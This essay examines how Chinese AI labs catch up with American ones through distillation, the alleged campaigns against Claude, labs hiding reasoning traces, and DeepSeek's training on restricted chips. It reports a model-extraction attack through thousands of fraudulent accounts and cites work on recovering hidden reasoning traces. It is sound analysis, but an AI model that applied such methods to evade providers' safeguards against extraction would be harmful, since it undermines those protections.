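Liang's account of the annotation shortage suggests another explanation, that the American laboratories have paid scientists to write more and better tasks. DeepSeek could test the two explanations by giving V4-Pro the same post-training as V4.1-Flash. If V4-Pro caught up on the scientific tasks, a lack of stored knowledge would be the main obstacle. If it still fell short, a shortage of expert-written tasks would be the more likely cause.

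## What training on another model's answers transfers

A follower that lacks good examples and tasks can have a stronger model write them, then train its own model on the results, a practice called distillation. American officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. One official, cited in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), said Washington believes this is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If so, followers can acquire much of what a leader knows from its model's answers, without seeing its methods.

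### Two meanings of distillation

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the technique to Google researchers, who developed it in 2015 for models that recognise images and speech. In this strict sense, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. For a language model, training minimises, at each position in a text,

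loss = −Σ (teacher's probability) × log(student's probability)

where the sum runs over every token that could come next. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is".

| Next word | Student's probability | Target in strict distillation | Target if the teacher writes "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Sydney | 30% | 7% | 0% |
| Melbourne | 10% | 3% | 0% |

In the current sense of "distillation", the student learns to predict text that the teacher wrote, as in the last column. The teacher would write "Sydney" about one time in 14, and the student would learn that mistake. Over many samples the targets average out to the teacher's probabilities, so both methods teach the same thing. But the student would need about 160 samples of this sentence to learn the 7% to within two percentage points, while the strict method gives the student that probability at once.

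The strict method needs the teacher's full probabilities, so a developer can use it only on a model it runs itself, either its own or an open-weight one. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose these probabilities, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The current method requires only sending questions and saving the replies. Every paying customer can do that, although the leading companies' terms of service restrict using the replies to train competing models.

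### How a follower uses a teacher

A typical project goes as follows.

1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skill it wants. According to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, this is now often the hardest part.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get that.
3. It discards wrong or poor answers, for example by running the code they contain.
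4. It trains the student to predict the remaining text, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
5. It continues with the student's own reinforcement learning.

A teacher model can also write practice tasks, clean up existing data or grade the student's attempts. According to Interconnects, most distillation is routine data cleaning, which uses many of the teacher's tokens to produce a few good ones for training.

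The answers are cheap by the standards of frontier development. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) puts the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000, and 20 billion, the size of Olmo 3's set of example answers, would cost $1 million. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, sees distillation as a way to rent compute. A company with money but too few chips can pay for answers it lacks the hardware to generate. On that view, distillation makes up for a shortage of chips and data more than for a shortage of skill.

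### What the students gain

In the best-known public test, DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. A note in Epoch AI's essay classes this as strict distillation, but training on text examples fits the current sense of the term. The essay compares the students with R1 on AIME, an older set of competition problems called MATH, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Model sizes are the number of weights each model uses per token.

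| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-weight student does almost as much calculation per token as R1 and scores within about 10 points of it on every test. The smallest student's score is 86% of R1's on MATH but only 36% of R1's on AIME. GPQA questions have four choices, so guessing alone scores 25%. R1 scores 46.5 points above that level, and the smallest student only 8.8 points above it.

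For small models, training on a good teacher's answers seems to help far more than RL alone. When DeepSeek repeated its R1-Zero experiment on a small Alibaba maths model, that model reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 55.5% for the 7-billion-weight student. The two started from different pretrained models, so the comparison is rough.

Epoch AI found that the compute saved by distillation depends heavily on the test. A model trained without distillation would need several times more pretraining compute to match the distilled models' GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude more to match their MATH scores. Because of this difference, Epoch AI was wary of relying on either figure and looked for evidence across broader sets of tests. It treats Olmo 3's sixfold saving in training tokens as an upper limit, because distillation was only one part of that recipe. It also notes that people comparing answers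 preferred GPT-5 to its smaller distilled version, GPT-5-mini, only about 56% of the time.

Based on this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold but not tenfold. A fivefold cut would turn a tenfold shortage of compute into a twofold one. Leaders also get some of this advantage, since they distil their own models, including some they never release.

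The effect on the replication discount depends on how much of the leader's spending went on things a teacher model can supply. Suppose 10 of the 25 units spent on engineering and data in the earlier example went on post-training examples and tasks, and a follower can get equivalents for one unit. Follower A's total then falls from 52 to 43, and its discount rises from 48% to 57%. The discount for Follower B, which could skip few experiments, rises from 18% to 27%. Neither saves anything on keeping its cluster running or on the final pretraining run.

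### The reported campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, compiles the counts and labels them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The last column multiplies each exchange count by Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

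| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Skills allegedly targeted | Rough tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 290–720 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers | 1.5–3.8 billion |

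In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says it identified those behind the attacks from IP addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Lambert thinks the larger totals could meaningfully improve a model's post-training but that DeepSeek's would have had a negligible effect. The second judgement may be too hasty, because at the top of his range, DeepSeek's exchanges contain about as much text as DeepSeek used to pass R1's skills to the Qwen students. But part of the alleged use was grading, in which Claude returns a score instead of text to imitate.

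In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) added StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Some of the details are hard to accept. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but all four Claude models on the list came out after R1. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which could explain some entries, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the alleged distillation period had ended.

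China's government rejects the accusations. In July, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said they lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). These two defences are in tension, since one denies the conduct and the other calls it normal.

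The charge of a double standard has some support. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. However, Moonshot publishes that model's weights, while Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. American companies also disagree about distillation. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) describes a July letter in which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urged officials not to confuse a standard method with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells chips to developers on both sides of the dispute, and Meta distils models itself.

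Chinese documents provide better evidence that distillation is common, because they don't rely on claims by Anthropic or the US government. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained a 72-billion-weight Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. However, most of the projects Reuters describes are small, and none shows how much a frontier model gained from distillation.

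### What the student still has to learn for itself

In distillation, the student model learns from the teacher's answers to the questions its developer thought to ask. The teacher may know how to repair a rare kind of database fault, but the student sees no example unless a prompt elicits one. Interconnects calls the benefits "very jagged", with the largest gains in areas where the follower has no training pipeline of its own. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A follower could collect prompts in that field and get a frontier model to answer them, which would give it a useful starting point, but it would have to repeat the process for the next field.

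Using the answers well also takes research. Researchers have repeatedly found that training on a particular teacher's text makes the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. According to Lambert, the developers of the leading open recipes for teaching reasoning had great difficulty updating them to use the strongest teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model often worked best as the teacher. A follower with unlimited access to the leader's best model might therefore gain less from it than the price suggests, at least until its staff learned to choose and mix sources.

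Training on another model's answers has a deeper limit on long tasks. Suppose a student trains on a teacher's successful repairs of bugs like the leap-year one, and in every example the agent opens a sensible file and proceeds from there. If the weaker student opens the wrong file at the third step on a new bug, nothing in its training shows it how to recover. In RL, the student makes this mistake during training, and over many attempts training favours the ones in which it turned back. Those attempts have to come from the student, because another model would make different mistakes. Interconnects notes that generating them takes most of the compute used in RL. Lambert therefore argues, and Epoch AI agrees, that a follower wanting a model that reasons well in many settings has to build its own environments and run large-scale RL.

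Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as "the start of a long, strenuous process" and says it matters less as RL contributes more of the final performance. He calls the idea that Chinese laboratories use the strongest American models as teachers during RL a misunderstanding. Grading by another model is messy, he says, and the laboratories couldn't afford to use Fable that way.

A newer technique, on-policy distillation, partly gets around the problem. The student writes its own answer, the teacher assigns probabilities to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student feedback on its own mistakes. But the technique is distillation in the strict sense, so it works best with a teacher that the developer runs on its own machines. Lambert says post-training increasingly depends on a version with several teachers. If that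 continues, a follower may learn more from its own specialised models and rivals' open-weight models than from closed frontier models.

### How much of the catching up does it explain?

Toner told the Senate that public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. She thought it helped somewhat but was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. She also thought it could speed up or replace certain stages of development but could not be used to steal a whole model. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

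Most participants in this debate have a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls, and Lambert has built open models that rely on distillation. Their arguments are more informative than the positions they take, and the timing of China's progress is one of the few ways to test those arguments.

SCSP estimates the gap between the best American and Chinese models from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 163 to 158. The three US agencies date the distillation campaigns they describe to late 2024 at the earliest, and most of them to mid-2025 or later, so most of the narrowing came before the publicly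 documented campaigns. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and OpenAI's and Google's new reasoning models could have widened the gap in 2025 whatever Chinese developers did. Still, the dates fit poorly with the view that distillation was the main cause of the narrowing.

Kimi K3 has become the most disputed case. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. A Moonshot employee, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record. Lambert also thinks the timing means that Fable probably had no effect on K3. Researchers interviewed in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of evidence. Two weeks would be enough to add some of Fable's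 answers to a last round of fine-tuning, particularly if a developer can redirect its collection in a day, as MiniMax allegedly did, but far too little for Fable to have supplied most of K3's ability. Moonshot could still have trained K3 on answers from older Claude models.

Some models have outperformed the models they were allegedly distilled from, at least on some tests. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models built by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) tested this claim with ten private hacking scenarios, including an account takeover at a major American bank. The vulnerabilities were not public, so developers could not have trained on them. Z.ai's GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed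 Opus 4.6, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus regularly did too. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better than GLM 5.1, so the American companies still led.

If GLM 5.1 learned from Opus 4.6, Z.ai's other work added ability that this teacher lacked; otherwise, Z.ai reached that level without its help. A student could also surpass one teacher by learning from several, and the US agencies accuse most of the companies of using several. But choosing among teachers and combining their answers is itself a skill that a follower has to develop. A distilled model can also surpass a larger one within a single company. Interconnects recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

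Cutting followers off from other models' answers would be another test of how much those answers matter. Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, expects only a temporary setback. It argues that the companies distil because China has few good suppliers of training data, and that such suppliers will appear once there is demand. It expected independent laboratories such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because laboratories inside large companies can draw on data from their other businesses. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of more than twice as many exchanges as MiniMax, which weakens that distinction. A large company may use a rival's answers because they are cheaper than producing its own, even if it doesn't need them.

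## What followers lose when leaders hide reasoning and stop publishing

A follower can train on a leading model's output only if the model returns it as text, and it can skip an experiment only if somebody reveals the result. Since 2023 the leading American companies have given outsiders less of this text and fewer results. They have stopped describing how they build their models, hidden the models' reasoning and kept some of the strongest models for selected customers.

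### The withdrawals in order

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights) and the share of the training mixture that came from each source. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 left out the size, architecture, data, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Followers lost OpenAI's own account of how it built the model, but they could still buy access to GPT-4 and read its full output.

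In September 2024 OpenAI also began hiding o1's reasoning traces and showing users only summaries. One reason was competition. OpenAI also wanted to check the traces for signs that the model was manipulating users, which meant leaving them unpolished, and it did not want to show customers unpolished text. Followers lost text they could have used directly to train a student model. They probably lost few clues to the method, since OpenAI's published sample traces had not revealed it. OpenAI also trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer, so part of the hidden reasoning still reached anyone who paid for answers.

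Google at first showed the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* counts among the model's key advantages over OpenAI's o1 and o3. In 2025 Google removed the raw reasoning traces from its API, the interface that other companies' programs use to run its models, and then from AI Studio, its site for trying models out. It offered summaries instead. Developers who had used the traces to find where a prompt went wrong complained in a forum thread called *Massive Regression*. A Google employee replied that raw traces might become a critical requirement in the long term, as models do more of their work while reasoning.

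Anthropic withdrew its reasoning traces in steps. In 2025 it began to summarise the reasoning of its Claude 4 models, which its developer guide *Extended thinking* explained as a way to prevent misuse. At first it summarised only the longer traces, and the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that users saw the vast majority of traces in full. According to the current guide, *Thinking*, no setting now returns the raw trace. Customers can ask for a summary written by a different model, but by default the newest models return no readable reasoning. The full trace arrives only in encrypted form, so that customers can send it back when a task continues.

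Since 31 August 2026 Anthropic has also limited how new customers can reuse those encrypted traces, and on its two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the limits apply to all customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the limits are meant to protect against distillation, and that the company sees the most abuse from new accounts. Some honest customers have to adapt their software, but Anthropic evidently thinks the traces are valuable enough to rivals to justify the inconvenience.

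Some companies also restrict access to the models that followers could use as teachers, by training on their answers. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, only organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. Everyone else can buy Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A follower can therefore still collect Fable's answers about accounting or ordinary programming, and is limited mainly in the two safeguarded fields. Followers lose more when a company doesn't release a model at all and keeps it as a teacher for its own products.

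### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, roughly tracks how much AI companies disclose. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The 2024 rise came largely from a change of method. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and each company published new information on about 17 of the 100 criteria.

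The fall in scores is harder to interpret because the criteria also changed. Wan and colleagues report that Mistral lost 37 points between 2024 and 2025, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Those six companies lost 15.5 points on average, so secretive newcomers such as xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 points each, do not explain the whole decline. But the researchers also rewrote the criteria and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them stricter. The new criteria did not cause at least one decline in disclosure, since AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

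The Index also covers much that a follower does not need. Only 34 of the 2025 criteria concern the data, compute and other resources that go into a model. The rest deal with the model itself, its release and its use. IBM scored 95, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. Yet DeepSeek's reports gave other developers a working method for training a model to reason. The low scores for training data matter more to followers, because they cannot work out the training data from the weights.

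### Full traces, summaries and bare answers

There is little evidence on how much a student model loses without the teacher's reasoning trace. Most published comparisons use small student models and short exam questions. The widest comparison is *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026).

1. Two open-weight teachers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, answered questions in maths, science, medicine and common sense. The researchers kept about 280,000 correct answers from each, together with the traces.
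2. Two other models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, rewrote every trace in a shorter form that was meant to keep the essential steps. The short versions averaged 9–21% of the original length.
3. The researchers trained students with 0.8 to 20 billion weights on the full traces, on the short versions or, for all but the largest student, on the answers alone.
4. The students then answered new questions, most of them multiple-choice.

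The table gives the students' overall scores with Qwen3.5 as the teacher and Meta's model as the summariser. The researchers fine-tuned the model by training only a small add-on to it.

| Student | Full traces | Summaries | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.8 billion weights | 52.8% | 50.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 65.7% | 62.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen, 9 billion weights | 86.2% | 83.0% | 78.1% |

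Full traces gave the best overall score in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. Summaries gave between 45% and 84% of the improvement that full traces gave over bare answers. Training on bare answers worked badly when the researchers adjusted all the weights. The 9-billion-weight Qwen student fell to 55.0%, and the smallest student scored almost nothing because it hardly ever stopped writing before the length limit. The researchers suspect that training all the weights on bare answers needs a different set-up, so those scores probably exaggerate the value of traces.

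In maths, summaries sometimes did better than full traces. The Llama student trained on long traces often ran out of space before it reached an answer, and it scored 45.8%, against 58.1% with summaries. Students can also do without much of a long trace. *Distilling the Essence* (2025) found that training on only the first half of each example kept about 94% of the performance on maths benchmarks.

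Relative to the full reasoning, the summaries that closed models return are about as long as the longest ones in this experiment. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) puts the hidden reasoning at about five times the length of the summary. The closest match is the set that Meta's model wrote from gpt-oss traces, at 21% of the original length. Students trained on those summaries scored 3.6 to 8.5 points below students trained on full traces. A company that wants to hinder copying could leave out steps that Griot and colleagues told their summarisers to keep. However, the 2026 paper also found that outsiders could sometimes recover hidden traces.

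Students learned far less from bare answers when the questions were not multiple-choice. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a Qwen student with 1.5 billion weights solved 74.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems after training on reasoning traces, but only 6.1% after training on answers alone. When the provider rewrote its traces to make them poor teaching material, a defence also tested in the paper, the student scored 13.6%. The gap between 74.9% and 6.1% overstates a real follower's loss. A student trained to answer without working will fail at sums it could do in steps, but a closed model's visible reply to a maths question usually includes some working.

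Only one of these experiments trained an agent with a closed model as the teacher. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) had Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 tasks on working copies of six websites, including a shop and a forum, then trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen student on the 2,322 successful attempts.

| Model | Test tasks completed |
|---|---|
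| Student before training | 31.0% |
| Student trained on the attempts with reasoning removed | 33.6% |
| Student trained on the attempts with reasoning | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, the teacher | 51.2% |

The student model lost three-quarters of its gain when the researchers removed the reasoning. Yet this reasoning was short, about 1,000 characters per step, and Gemini succeeded more often on the training tasks when set to think less. Google had already stopped returning raw traces, so the text that closed models still return can help a follower considerably.

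Reasoning text does not always help. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026), researchers condensed records of a model's work into written instructions and gave them to the model with each new task. Instructions drawn from records without reasoning recovered at least 55% of the advantage that reasoning gives. On one benchmark, adding the reasoning to the records lowered the score by ten points, although the researchers could not rule out noise.

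A follower that has only the leader's answers might ask another model to write reasoning that leads to them. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that student models trained on such reasoning scored 16.2 points lower on 500 maths problems than those trained on reasoning written without seeing the answer. Models that know the answer tend to state it early instead of working it out. The leader's answers are more useful as an answer key for the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. Followers can therefore still use the leader's answers to train a model when the reasoning is hidden, but more slowly.

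### A reasoning model trained without traces

Microsoft took the slower route with MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, using no other company's model as a teacher. The model started reinforcement learning "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces", according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*. The team also tried to remove AI-written text from the pretraining data.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
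| AIME 2025, mathematics exam | 97.0% |
| AIME 2026, mathematics exam | 94.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming problems | 87.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 52.8% |

R1 scored 75% on the 2025 exam. Microsoft rates its model as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks, which puts it behind the best closed models of the time. This shows that a follower can build a strong model without reasoning traces, but not that it can reach the frontier.

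Microsoft instead needed large amounts of computing and data, and a long training process. It pretrained the model on about 8,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, using 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text that it processed itself, then another 3.55 trillion tokens that emphasised science, maths and code. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, uses about as many weights per token but learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so Microsoft's pretraining took roughly twice as much calculation. The team then ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps and trained three specialist models, one for science and maths, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, before combining them.

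It also needed many experiments. The team tested design changes on models of increasing size, from 365 million to 36 billion weights used per token, to see which gains held up. One test compared the team's layout, which uses a mixture of experts in every other layer, with two layouts that use one in every layer. All three needed about the same amount of calculation to reach the same result, but on Microsoft's machines the team's layout took only 73–82% as long as the others. A follower could copy the layout from the report but would have to repeat the timing tests on its own hardware.

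Microsoft saved effort by reading what others had published. Its MAI-Thinking-1 model takes its attention pattern from Google's Gemma 3 and the compressed form of its expert layers from NVIDIA, and it draws on work by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team. DeepSeek's account of R1 had also been public for 17 months. But Microsoft is an unusual follower, because its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to some of OpenAI's confidential research methods. If its model team used them, MAI-Thinking-1 is weaker evidence of what an outsider can do.

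Microsoft AI accepts that distillation is faster, but argues that abilities gained by imitation are less robust and harder to steer over long training runs. It has a commercial reason to prefer this view because it advertises the model's "clean" data to business customers. Its report gives much stronger evidence that a company can do without distillation than that a company should avoid it.

### Who pays for the secrecy

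In the earlier example, follower A reached a replication discount of 57% because it could spend one unit to replace ten units of the leader's post-training examples and tasks. Suppose that hiding reasoning traces raises that cost from one unit to five. Follower A's total cost then rises from 43 to 47, and its discount falls to 53%. The discount could fall much further if leaders stopped publishing their methods. If follower A could then skip no more experiments than follower B, its discount would fall from 57% to B's 27%.

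The larger loss falls mainly on the first follower to attempt a new method. After DeepSeek published its failed experiments for R1, later developers could avoid repeating them, no matter what OpenAI kept secret. Chinese laboratories continue to publish detailed methods, and Ai2 has released nearly the whole recipe for Olmo 3. Each follower that publishes makes part of a leader's secret public, so the leader's secrecy delays the field by about as long as the first such follower takes to work out the method.

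That protection depends on the followers' own choices. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect tells Lambert that MiniMax had made its licences increasingly restrictive. Alibaba, however, had just announced that its next large model would have open weights, and China's president had committed the country to openness. Lambert had expected the gap between closed and open models to grow, but it seemed to be shrinking. He and Brand suggest several causes unrelated to secrecy, including more chips and more purchases of outside data. The narrowing gap therefore shows that hidden traces did not stop the Chinese laboratories, though hiding them may still have had an effect.

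Hiding reasoning traces probably hurts small developers most, because they cannot afford large-scale reinforcement learning and would otherwise train directly on the best model's reasoning. They can use open-weight models such as gpt-oss, which show their traces in full, but those models are weaker. Well-funded followers lose mainly time and money, as Microsoft's example suggests. The large Chinese laboratories fall between the two. They already run their own reinforcement learning, but Lù and Reddy's result suggests that reasoning text could still save them work on agents.

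Restricting a model's release matters only in the fields the restriction covers. Even there, followers may need the model as a teacher less than its owner assumes, since GLM 5.1 beat its alleged teacher in Lebovic's hacking tests.

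## How DeepSeek and others built their own know-how on limited chips

Leading labs can hide their models' reasoning and stop publishing, but a follower can still learn by running its own machines. DeepSeek is the best-documented example, because it has published papers on its clusters as well as its models. Its early engineering aimed to save money, and it later worked with chips that NVIDIA had slowed to comply with US export rules.

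### A cheaper cluster

High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm that founded DeepSeek, built a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2 in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it used 10,000 NVIDIA A100 chips in the version that fits ordinary server slots. Its servers had 83% of the speed of NVIDIA's own A100 servers for 60% of the price. With a simpler network as well, the whole cluster cost about half as much as one built from NVIDIA's servers.

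The drawback was that eight chips shared one network card, while NVIDIA's server had nine. NVIDIA's standard software for combining gradients ran slowly on this hardware. After consulting AMD and NVIDIA, the engineers traced the problem to a feature missing from the servers' AMD processors. They wrote HFReduce, replacement software that works around the missing feature.

1. Each chip copies its gradient to the server's main memory and keeps calculating.
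2. The server's processor adds up the eight gradients.
3. The servers exchange these sums over the network and combine them.
4. Each processor sends the result back to its chips.

HFReduce moved 6.3–8.1 gigabytes per second (GB/s) between servers, compared with 1.6–4.8 GB/s for NVIDIA's software. The engineers had calculated that it could reach about 12 GB/s. They traced the shortfall to two chips in each server that shared a connection to the processor.

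They also wrote their own file system, 3FS, which spreads data over 180 storage servers and can read 8 terabytes per second. When many storage servers answered one machine at once, they overloaded its connection. Each server now needs the receiving machine's approval before it sends, and the machine limits how many send at once. This slows each request slightly but keeps total throughput high. Training jobs can therefore save a checkpoint every five minutes, in a few seconds each time, so a crash loses at most five minutes of work.

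The Fire-Flyer paper by An and colleagues cites "four years of design, construction, and operation" and puts the software team at several dozen developers. Nine of the 15 people who wrote DeepSeek's 2025 paper on the hardware behind its V3 model had also worked on the Fire-Flyer paper.

### Saving calculation and memory in V3

DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for China. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. In most layers, a router sends each token to eight of 256 small networks, called experts, and every token also goes through one shared expert. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training V3 takes about a tenth as much calculation per token as training the largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses all of its 405 billion weights for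 each token.

Routers tend to overuse a few experts. Developers usually correct this by adding a penalty to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory. To write a new token, a model uses stored numbers for every earlier token, and each of its many attention heads normally keeps its own set. MLA compresses the numbers for each token into one short list that all the heads share, and rebuilds each head's set when needed. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up 9 gigabytes instead of 66, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

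DeepSeek also did most of V3's calculations in 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of the usual 16-bit format. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range. If a row contains one value of 1,000 and many near 0.002, scaling the whole row to fit the 1,000 rounds the small values to zero. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three measures against this.

1. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, of 128 values each for the data passing through the model, so that an extreme value spoils only its own group.
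2. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products, and in one test this caused errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek moved the running total into a 32-bit format after every 128 products.
3. It kept sensitive parts, such as attention and the router, in more precise formats.

In trials of 8-bit training on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. NVIDIA's chips had supported 8-bit training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier large open model that had been trained with it.

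### Hiding the slow links

To comply with the export rules, NVIDIA cut the speed of the links between chips in an H800 server from 900 to 400 GB/s. Mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on fast links because each token has to travel to its experts and back in every layer that uses them. In V3, moving tokens took about as long as calculating with them, so chips that did the two in turn would have spent about half their time not calculating.

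DeepSeek first reduced the traffic between servers, where connections are slowest. A group of eight servers held the 256 experts, and a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek limited the router to experts on at most four. The system sends one copy of the token to each of those servers, which then passes it over faster internal links to the right chips. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers.

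DeepSeek then used a schedule called DualPipe to overlap the remaining network traffic with computation. DualPipe divides each stage of the work into attention, sending tokens to the experts, running the experts and collecting the results. It pairs a batch of text moving forwards through the model with one moving backwards to produce gradients, so the network can carry tokens for one batch while the chip runs attention or experts for the other.

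This needed a lot of manual tuning. Some of each chip's processing units have to manage the traffic, and the engineers adjusted how many to assign, settling on 20. They wrote part of the code in NVIDIA's low-level instruction language to disturb the other units less. They also avoided splitting the calculation for a single layer across chips, a common technique that works badly over slow links.

Even with all this, V3's chips reached only about 44% of their theoretical 16-bit speed. Export rules also limited the cluster's size. Zhao and colleagues say the cluster's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000.

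### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek disclosed the compute for V3's final run and priced it at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
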